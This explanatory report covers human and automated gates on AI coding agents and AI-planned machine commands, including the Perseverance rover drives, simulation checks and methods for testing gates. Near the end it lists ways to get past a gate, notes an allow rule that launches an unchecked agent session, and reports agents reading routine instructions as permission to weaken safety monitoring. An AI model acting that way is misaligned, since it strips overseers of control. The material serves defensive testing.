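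Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects. If two reviewers each caught that share and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 1 − (0.61 × 0.61), or about 63%. In practice the figure is probably lower, because a defect that one person overlooks is often hard for the next person too. Each may also read less carefully, expecting the other to find any problems.

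The same reasoning applies to an AI reviewer. It can read every line of a long change without tiring, but if it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, it may repeat that agent's misunderstanding.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Several studies have measured how projects on GitHub review agent-written code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. They also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. These are their counts as shares of all pull requests in each group:

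| Recorded review | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, compared projects | Human-written, compared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 12% | 24% | 14% |

Within the same projects, agent-written pull requests were slightly more likely to receive a review than human-written ones. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. Much of the missing review behind the 61% figure therefore seems to reflect how particular projects work, and many of them review little of anyone's code. The figures also count pull requests rather than merges, and a maintainer can read a change carefully without recording a review.

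In the compared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues interpret this as a shift from evaluating code to steering agents. But the two overlap, because someone who tells an agent to fix a fault has usually noticed it first. Their remaining category, ordinary human review, includes comments as brief as "thanks", so it doesn't measure how closely anyone read the code.

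Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, studied a much larger set to find out which AI products review one another's work. They identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. The share in Duma and colleagues' full sample was 35%. Popular projects may be more likely to use AI reviewers, and the two studies also identified agents differently.

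In 208,145 of the 248,641 pull requests, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it, and in 45,269 a different product did (some had both). Of these pull requests, Copilot reviewed most of its own, OpenAI's Codex reviewed roughly half of its own, and another product reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's.

Three of the four reviewers that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare left, on average, 58% to 65% more comments on pull requests from their own product than on other pull requests. But a small number of pull requests with very many comments caused most of the gap, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of changes. A reviewer can also leave many comments about style and miss the one serious defect. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb don't claim that the reviews were correct, and they couldn't determine whether a person had also reviewed the code.

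The study's data end five months before GitHub let Copilot's approval count towards a merge, so they show how common AI review had become when people still had to supply any approval Copilot couldn't give. The same habits may have greater consequences now.

Other work suggests that agents' code takes some effort to review and that reviewers often don't accept the first version. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite a 2025 study of Claude Code by Watanabe and colleagues, in which 45.1% of merged pull requests had needed further changes. An extra round may mean that the code was worse, that the reviewer was stricter, or that asking an agent for another attempt is easier than asking a colleague.

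None of these figures gives the miss rate of a pull-request review, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a better test: planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model or an unrelated one. Until someone publishes such a test, a team that replaces human approval with AI approval has little basis for estimating what the AI will miss.

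### When a standard requires someone other than the author

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which requires them to review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release. They may use automated tools or review the code manually. A manual reviewer must know how to review code and write it securely, and must not be the code's original author. Management must also approve the results of a manual review before release.

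The rule that someone other than the author must review the code is easy to apply when one engineer writes it and another reads it. It is harder to apply when an engineer asks an agent to write a payment form and then reviews the pull request. The engineer could count as the reviewer if the model is considered the author, but a second person has to review the code if the engineer is.

The second reading fits the purpose of the rule much better. The engineer chose the task, supplied the assumptions and may have approved the agent's plan, so the engineer's review is likely to miss a mistake in any of these. Treating the model as the author would let one person take a change from request to release, which a separate reviewer is meant to prevent.

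If Copilot's approval satisfies a repository's rule, GitHub will allow the merge, but the business may still not have met a requirement for review by another individual. The automated review might instead satisfy the standard as an automated tool, but the business would need to justify that to its assessor. The repository settings should require human approval wherever the business relies on manual review.

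It also helps to record the agent and the person separately. According to The Next Web, every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs show which person it acted for, who remains responsible for it. With a similar record for each pull request, an assessor can see who assigned the task, which agent wrote the code and who approved it, and check that the person who assigned the task didn't also approve the code.

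But a name on an approval doesn't prove that the person could have found the problem. The same article reports IBM's warning that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. A fair sign-off requires a reviewer who understands the affected system, has time to read the change and can refuse it.

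## Simulating and signing off commands for machines

A mistake in a command written by a model can physically damage a rover, robot arm or drone, and restoring a backup won't repair it. In 2009, NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in soft sand on Mars, and engineers tried for months but never freed it.

Commands for physical machines are often easier to check than shell commands. Engineers usually have a good simulator already, because they needed one to test commands written by people. They also have time to use it, since a factory can wait an hour for a new robot program. A gate can therefore run the whole command sequence in simulation, show an engineer the predicted result and keep the real machine still until the engineer signs off.

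### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, worked with Anthropic and used its Claude models.

Planners on Earth cannot steer a Mars rover live because signals take roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way, according to Buntz (2026) in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. They send a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and see the results later. The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints.

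NASA and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe how Claude took over the choice of waypoints:

1. Engineers gave Claude Code data and experience from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude studied images taken from orbit, along with data on slopes, and identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that NASA developed for an earlier rover mission.
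4. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover that they use every day. It checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's projected positions.
5. Engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes.
6. They sent the plans to Mars, and the rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

In one of the step 5 changes, the engineers divided the route through a narrow corridor, with sand ripples on both sides, more finely than Claude had. Images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. It is unclear from the two accounts whether the engineers then simulated the changed route again. A team that copies this arrangement should rerun the simulation, because a small correction can introduce a new error.

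NASA's map of the second drive shows that human drivers set the opening stretch, using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead. NASA's announcement is therefore too strong in describing the route as created "without the input of human route planners". The map also marks "keep-in zones", and AutoNav may choose paths only inside them, so a fixed boundary limited where the rover could go even after sign-off.

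### Time saved, and later drives

JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude in this way will halve the time they spend planning routes. The estimate is based on very little driving, and neither organisation has published the hours behind it. It is also unclear whether it includes time spent on the engineers' review or on collecting material for Claude.

There appears to be no public record of a third AI-planned drive. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes. In October, JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described the waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth". JPL may have planned more drives with Claude without announcing them, but the two known drives account for only about 1% of the 45 kilometres Perseverance had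 covered by October.

According to the same announcement, the rover has driven more than 90% of its distance using AutoNav. AutoNav is software on the rover, separate from Claude, that steers between waypoints regardless of who chose them, so the figure is not evidence about Claude.

### What each check contributed

The checks on the Mars drives caught different kinds of problem:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can let through |
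|---|---|---|
| Command language | An instruction the rover has no command for | A valid command to drive into deep sand |
| Simulator | Commands that don't work with the rover's software, or a predicted hazard on the route | A hazard missing from its model of the ground |
| Engineer | A hazard visible in images the model never saw | A hazard that no available image shows |
| Keep-in zones | A path outside the approved ground | Trouble inside the approved ground |

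Like any restricted language, the commands limit what the model can request, but they don't prevent bad choices within those limits. The simulator predicts what the commands will do. A route can tip the rover over even if every line is correct, and a person reading the commands might not notice.

In the one change that Anthropic describes in detail, the engineers contributed better information. If they gave Claude the ground-level images next time, it might handle the corridor correctly by itself and their review would add less, but somebody would still have to know that the images exist and matter for that stretch.

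### Errors that appear only when the program runs

Two studies from 2026 show how many faults a simulator can find in programs that look correct.

In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had a model write programs for an ABB industrial robot arm. The model could consult ABB's manual and 106 working examples from a vehicle manufacturer. Two checks tested whether each program was complete and whether it used the tools and signals the user had named. The program then ran on a virtual controller in RobotStudio, ABB's simulation software, which returned error messages, joint angles and object positions. The model used these to correct the program.

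In one task, the robot picked up boxes with a suction cup and released them on a pallet. When the boxes were 100 millimetres tall, the program released each one with the tool 40 millimetres above its top. When the boxes were 200 millimetres tall, the same setting put the tool inside the box, 60 millimetres below its top, and the box did not come free. Every line of the program was valid and the arm could reach every position, so the check for completeness found nothing wrong. The second check didn't model the shape of the suction cup. The simulation exposed the fault because the program could test whether the box had stopped moving with the tool.

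A second task, stacking 14 of the taller boxes in a pyramid, failed in two further ways. The first two attempts included positions the arm couldn't reach. The third placed six boxes before one of the wrist joints went out of range. That fault built up over repeated movements, so a trial of the first few boxes would have missed it.

*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) tested a similar approach on drones. The system first checks a program's syntax, the functions it calls and whether it includes every part of the mission. It then runs the program on a simulated drone and checks the flight path. A program that fails at any stage goes back to the model with an explanation. If the model still fails after a set number of attempts, a person takes over.

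The researchers tried five kinds of mission that combine flying with tasks such as delivering parcels or inspecting towers. The model wrote 293 programs, of which 151 passed the code checks, but 103 of those failed later. With only the code checks, delivery flights hit a building in 8 of 10 runs.

The code checks still helped. With up to three rewrites, 44% of runs succeeded with the code checks alone, 56% with the path check alone and 88% with both. Without the code checks, the code for some search missions called functions incorrectly, and a drone's path doesn't always reveal that fault.

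### Bad programs that pass the simulation

A simulator records what happened, but a person or program must still judge whether the result is acceptable. For simple navigation, AeroEval compares the drone's path with a reference path and allows an error of up to two metres at each waypoint. More complex missions have many acceptable paths, so a language model reads the list of the drone's positions and a written description of the obstacles, then decides whether the drone did what the user asked.

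This model was often too lenient. Experts rejected 12 of 15 recorded paths, and the model accepted 3 of those 12. With so few cases the true rate is uncertain, but Astu and colleagues conclude that the model can't provide assurance by itself. They count a run as successful when both stages accept a program, so the 88% success rate depends partly on the same lenient model. The 95% they report for navigation is more reliable because it is based on measured distances. A program could also measure the distance to each obstacle in the complex missions, but AeroEval leaves that to the model.

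A simulation can also run without errors but compute something other than what the user asked for. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) studied programs that analyse electricity grids. These programs don't operate switches, but engineers may act on their results. The researchers created 2,000 tasks, each with a known numerical answer. Their system gave the model documentation for the functions it was likely to need, ran its program in a grid simulator and allowed up to three repairs. This raised accuracy by 32 to 56 percentage points for all but the smallest model.

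The researchers then examined a sample of 610 programs that had returned the right number, and estimated that only 81.5% had carried out the requested analysis. The others had used the wrong grid, left out a requested change or read the wrong table of results. For example, an engineer might ask for the highest load on any line after one line is disconnected. A program that doesn't disconnect it may still return the right number if that line carried little power, but the same program could be badly wrong on another grid.

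Automatic checks caught about nine in ten of these cases, but fewer than half of the programs they flagged were actually wrong. Of every 1,000 programs that return the right number, about 185 will have done the wrong analysis. The checks would flag about 167 of these and miss about 18, and an engineer would have to review more than 330 flagged programs to confirm the 167. The checks are useful for deciding which programs to review first, but they don't replace review.

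Wu, Wang and Fan call for an expert to review every output used for critical work, such as setting the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. They would allow spot checks for routine analyses once the system has been tested on the site's own work.

| Study | Success without the new system | Success with it | Test on real equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Chen and colleagues, robot arm | No comparable figure | Both pyramid tasks completed, one after several corrections | None |
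| Astu and colleagues, drones | 55% of navigation tasks, 34% of complex missions | 95% and 88% | Three supervised flights |
| Wu, Wang and Fan, grid analysis | 6% on average for ten models | 49% | None, as the programs only analyse |

The success rates measure different things, so they don't show which system is best. People kept an important role in all three systems. Engineers built the simulated robot cell beforehand and confirmed the final results. An expert reviewed each drone program before its real flight. All three real drone flights succeeded, but they took place in an open field. This was an easy test because the programs' common fault was flying into buildings.

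### Limits of simulation and of two successes

A simulator can predict only the effects its developers included. The robot study did not test the separate controller that stops a real arm when a person comes too close, so its results do not show whether the arm can work safely near people.

Wheel slip is a similar problem on Mars. According to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), Perseverance's navigation software plans paths that are safe given the shape of the ground, but shape alone doesn't fully predict how a vehicle may slip. The study covers the software on the rover, not JPL's simulator on Earth, which may model slip better. Still, the loss of the Spirit rover in soft sand shows how serious this kind of gap can be. Even a simulator that checks 500,000 variables can leave out an important one.

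Data from real drives can help fill such gaps. *Learning to Drive on Mars* uses records from about 500 Martian days to predict which ground is hard to cross. Rover planners also study each drive afterwards. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the options the rover evaluated on 10 December, which helps planners understand why it took its path. Comparing predicted and actual positions after every drive would show where the simulator is wrong before the error causes an accident.

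The two successful drives are weak evidence about rare failures, so confidence in the method has to come mainly from the quality of the checks. Even if half of all AI-planned drives failed, two in a row would succeed one time in four. To be 95% confident that fewer than one drive in 1,000 fails, JPL would need about 3,000 successful drives in a row. Perseverance had spent only 2,006 Martian days on the planet by 11 October 2026, so even a drive every day would not have been enough.

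### Why software work is different

In AeroEval, the fastest type of drone mission took about 115 seconds to go from request to accepted program, and the slowest took 2.4 hours. A coding agent may issue hundreds of shell commands an hour, and at 115 seconds each, 300 commands would take more than nine hours to check. Trial runs in a disposable copy are much faster, but they show only what happens inside the copy.

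Software also depends on things that are hard to simulate, such as other companies' services, colleagues' unfinished work and customers' behaviour. These can change between the check and the real run, while the ground on Mars changes far less between being photographed and the rover's arrival.

The human review is even harder to copy. A rover planner checks one route, knows the vehicle and has a strong reason to look closely, whereas a developer who had to read a simulation report for every command would soon tire of doing so.

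Simulation and sign-off suit the few software changes that resemble a rover drive, such as altering a live database or replacing the settings of a company's whole network. These changes are infrequent, can do lasting damage and usually allow time for a rehearsal. A team can run the exact change on a recent copy of the database, compare the result with what it expected, and have someone who knows the data sign off before the real run.

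## Measuring what a gate costs and whether it works

Rehearsing a database change and having someone sign it off may take an engineer an afternoon. To judge whether this or any other gate is worthwhile, a team needs to know what the staff time costs and how often the gate catches a serious mistake.

### The costs to count

Answering approval prompts is the most visible cost, but a full count has six parts:

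- Interruptions take the time a person spends reading and answering, plus the time they need to get back to their own work.
- Waiting leaves an agent or a finished change idle. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. An unanswered prompt at 10:05 would have cost the whole night's work.
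- False blocks make the agent redo or abandon legitimate work, and users spend time overriding them.
- Computing covers the reviewer's model calls, snapshots and simulations. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on its individual and Team plans for the reviewer's calls, so this cost no longer appears on their bills, although Anthropic still bears it.
- Upkeep is the work of writing and revising rules. Before the healthcare company Garner Health adopted auto mode, its staff maintained lists of approved commands by hand.
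- Senior reviewers may spend the time that authors save. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), engineering leaders surveyed by the software company Atlassian said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

For Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how many requests the reviewer refuses, how much delay it adds and how often users override it. These figures come from the agent's logs. The logs don't show how many hours people spend maintaining rules or reviewing finished code, so a team has to ask them.

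### Six hours or ninety seconds

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have produced 720 prompts, while Auto-review stopped for the user three times. Assuming the user spends 30 seconds on each, manual approval would take six hours and Auto-review 90 seconds.

The result depends on the assumptions used in the table below, which are that a person's time is worth $100 an hour and that asking about all 720 actions would stop one more dangerous action per million than Auto-review does. The last column shows how much damage that action would have to cause to justify the cost of the extra prompts.

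| Time per prompt | 720 prompts | 3 prompts | Extra cost per 10,000 actions | Break-even damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 hour | 15 seconds | $100 | $10,000 |
| 30 seconds | 6 hours | 90 seconds | $600 | $60,000 |
| 2 minutes | 24 hours | 6 minutes | $2,400 | $240,000 |

The top row looks cheap, but someone who answers in five seconds has probably not read the command and will stop fewer dangerous ones.

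A less arbitrary estimate, from the tester study, is about 175,000 prompts for each extra dangerous command stopped, if one command in 1,000 is dangerous. At 30 seconds a prompt and $100 an hour, reviewing them would take about 1,460 hours and cost $146,000. Most single commands can't do that much damage, though some can.

A slower gate pays for itself more easily when it covers few actions. Suppose a person spends five minutes reviewing each of the ten most consequential actions in every 10,000. The reviews take 50 minutes and cost about $83. If they prevent one disaster in every million actions, they break even when a disaster would cost $8,300. Losing a live customer database could cost far more.

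Delay also matters less when no person has to wait. Caper, the research system that judges each command by its effects, took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide. At that rate, checking 10,000 commands would take nearly nine hours, longer than the 720 prompts would. But only the agent waits, so the developer can do something else or run several agents at once.

### When false alarms outweigh the benefit

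Checks that only report problems have a cost too, because someone has to investigate each report. OpenAI's work on automated code review, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, puts the expected value of a reported defect as:

value = P(correct) × savings − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct report saves an hour, checking any report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The average report then saves a net 27.5 minutes if 70% of reports are correct, but loses 10 minutes if only 20% are. The break-even point is one correct report in three.

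OpenAI let its code reviewer miss some defects in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass tools that raise too many. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Other teams can easily track the same share, but it is an imperfect measure of whether comments are correct, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

This reasoning suits advice about ordinary bugs. A gate that protects something irreplaceable can raise many more false alarms and still be worthwhile, because each correct refusal prevents a much larger loss.

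### Do lighter gates increase output?

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck, writing for the company, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Auto mode removes most prompts by design, which largely explains the ninefold difference. It may not have caused the 25% increase in pull requests, because users chose the mode themselves. Developers who run several agents at once have more reason to choose it and would probably open more pull requests anyway. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after the switch.

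A company could find out more by moving its teams to auto mode in random order and comparing the teams that have switched with those that haven't yet. The trial should run for several months, because productivity tends to dip for one to three months after an organisation adopts AI before it rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

The trial should also count finished work, because extra pull requests may wait at the next gate. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as her team's bottlenecks.

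### What happens to review

The best evidence on this comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used records from an engineering analytics platform and compared firms before and after they adopted AI tools. Because firms adopted at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of adoption from industry-wide trends. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the figures from their November update, which covers 655 firms:

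| Measure | Change after firms adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Review takes a lot of effort at these firms, but reviewers don't seem to be approving everything by reflex. They comment more and send a larger share of changes back, and the extra code hasn't brought a clear rise in reported bugs. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages.

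Hiring more reviewers would relieve the shortage only slowly, since people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A rule like Amazon's two-reviewer requirement takes up more of that small group's time, because the second reviewer has to come from it too.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that gains in writing code similarly shrink before release. Among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, three generations of AI tools together increased commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in general. Testing, design and product decisions also fall between a commit and a release, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from review.

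Evidence on quality is mixed. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025). *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, summarises the report's finding that organisations that use more AI deliver more software but have less stable delivery. This is a correlation, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with the steady bug reports in Chen and Stratton's data, because a team can release a faulty change and reverse it before anyone files a bug.

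Baolin and Harvey also analysed 1,110 written comments from Google engineers. In many of them, engineers said the time saved on writing code went into checking it. Authors could produce very large changes quickly, but reviewers still had to read every line.

Adding an AI reviewer may not shorten the queue for agents' code. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bot-written pull requests reviewed by Copilot merged at a rate 21.5% lower than pull requests Copilot hadn't reviewed. The groups also differ in who wrote the code, so the gap may have little to do with Copilot's reviews.

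### A survey that links outages to AI code

In *AI code causes real world production outages*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes a survey in which 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

The survey covered 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Undo, which commissioned it, sells debugging tools and benefits if companies worry about faulty code. The leaders themselves decided which incidents were linked to AI, and one was enough for a large company to count towards the 81%. There is no matching figure for code written by people. The survey shows that many leaders blame AI tools for at least one incident, but it can't show whether AI code causes more outages or whether a stricter gate would have prevented them.

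### Testing a gate with planted actions

A team can measure its own gate by planting harmless stand-ins for dangerous actions:

1. Write stand-ins for what the gate should stop, such as deleting a disposable database with a realistic name, or sending a fake password to a server the team controls.
2. Mix them with ordinary requests. To test people, change only the text of the prompt, as Anthropic did in its tester study. To test an automated reviewer, submit the stand-in like any other action and have the harness discard it after the decision.
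3. Include harmless actions that look alarming, such as deleting a folder that the next build will recreate.
4. Record every catch, miss and false block.
5. Repeat the test late in long sessions, when people have already answered 50 or more prompts.

Staff should know that tests will happen, but not when. The team should use the results to improve the gate rather than to grade individuals, because people who are graded may start refusing harmless requests to protect themselves.

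The number of trials follows from a standard formula, where *p* is the expected catch rate and *m* the margin of error at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

The formula gives the largest number of trials when *p* is 0.5, which is 96 for a margin of 10 percentage points. A gate that catches 48 of 96 stand-ins therefore has a true catch rate of roughly 40% to 60%. The early and late tests need 96 trials each, which would usually be enough to detect a fall as large as the one in the tester study, from about 17% to 5%. The trials should involve many people and varied actions, because 96 prompts shown to four developers provide much less information than 96 shown to different people.

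A sample of 96 harmless actions is far too small to measure a low false-block rate. A reviewer that wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless actions would probably stop none of the 96. Ordinary use provides a larger sample. Someone can check every action the gate refused, count the mistakes, and divide by the total number of harmless actions.

### Checking what got through

Planted actions cover only the dangers the testers thought of. Jarmak therefore recommends also checking a sample of the actions the gate allowed, with extra attention to the kinds it is likely to miss.

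A sample that over-represents risky actions needs reweighting. Suppose a gate allowed 9,000 routine actions and 1,000 risky ones, and a team checks 100 of each. It finds no dangerous actions in the routine sample and five in the risky one. Five in 100 risky actions scales to 50 in 1,000, so the best estimate is that 50 of the 10,000 allowed actions were dangerous, or 0.5%. Pooling the two samples without reweighting would give 2.5%, five times that estimate. If the gate also stopped 150 dangerous actions, its estimated miss rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%.

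The gate also has to enforce its decisions. Besides removing each component in turn, Jarmak suggests trying several ways past the gate in a contained copy of the system:

- rejecting an action and attempting it by another route;
- changing an action after someone has approved it;
- reusing an expired approval;
- letting a request time out.

The tester then inspects the system itself to see whether the action took effect.

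### Signs that a gate is failing

Tests take time, so a team also needs signs it can watch from week to week. Most of them can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| People approve nearly everything | Nearly everything is safe | The catch rate for planted actions |
| Answers arrive within seconds | The actions are small and familiar | Whether reviewers can say what they approved |
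| Allow rules become broader | A project needs new tools | Whether a rule permits arbitrary programs |
| More sessions run in unrestricted modes | They run in disposable containers | Where those sessions run and what they can reach |
| A script continues when a check is missing | None | Whether other scripts have the same fault |

Fast approvals are hard to interpret. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that in one set of agent-written pull requests, 57.7% of those merged were merged within six minutes. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some of the fast merges may come from developers who had already watched the agent work, and others may be automatic.

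A slow merge doesn't prove careful review, because time to merge includes waiting for tests, colleagues and release dates (*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, 2026). A better approach combines records with direct questions, as in *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up. It measured the time to a first approval by someone other than the pull request's author, and privately asked the two engineers whether they read every changed line of agent-built pull requests.

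Counting allow rules doesn't measure how much they permit. In one configuration file, Trębacz and colleagues found a narrow-looking entry that made the rest of the allow list almost irrelevant. It always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another Codex session with its checks turned off.

A high approval rate can also hide useful work. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its target or time range. Removing that reviewer would let those errors through. Records should therefore distinguish requests that reviewers approved unchanged from those they corrected first.

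### Who may change the gate

An agent should not be able to change the settings that restrict it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. These settings should therefore be stored outside the folders the agent can write to, and changing them should require a credential the agent doesn't have.

Developers can reasonably tighten their own gates whenever they like, but loosening a gate that protects a shared system should need approval from someone responsible for that system. Anthropic lets administrators set the default mode for a whole organisation, turn off auto mode, and add prohibitions that the reviewer will enforce even if a user asks for the action.

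The person who controls a gate shouldn't be judged only on speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company committed to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A manager with that target has a reason to weaken review. Woodruff warns that a dashboard would show the same improvement whether reviewers had better tools or had stopped reading.

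Jarmak recommends loosening gates for one type of action at a time. Hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace passwords. A good record also applies only to the model and harness that produced it, so a major update requires new tests. Jarmak would keep human approval permanently for irreversible actions with wide effects.

If someone bypasses the gate in an emergency, the record should show who authorised the bypass, why, what it covered and what still needs checking.

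### Matching actions to gates

Some engineers already change gates according to the task. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so they aren't a representative sample, but their choices are sensible because they save human attention for actions that are hard to undo.

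| Type of action | Suitable gate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching ordinary project files | No prompt, with secrets kept out of reach | Finding and protecting the secrets |
| Editing project files and running tests | Sandbox or separate copy, then review of the result | Legitimate work that fails in the sandbox, and a long final review |
| Large or unclear task | Approval of a plan before changes begin | Delay at the start |
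| Installing packages or contacting a new server | Sandbox, with an automated reviewer for exceptions | False blocks and computing |
| Repeated business task, such as sending a standard report | External interpreter with a fixed list of operations | Building and maintaining the operations |
| Sending a message to other people | Outbox that holds the message until someone approves it | Waiting |
| Merging code into the main version | Review by someone who knows the affected system | Time of senior reviewers |
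| Deploying to a critical system | Enforced approval of the exact version | Slower releases |
| Deleting live data or making a large payment | Rehearsal where possible, then approval of the exact effect by one or two people | Preparation and scarce expert time |
| Moving a physical machine | Simulation, an engineer's sign-off and fixed physical limits | Building the simulator and keeping it accurate |
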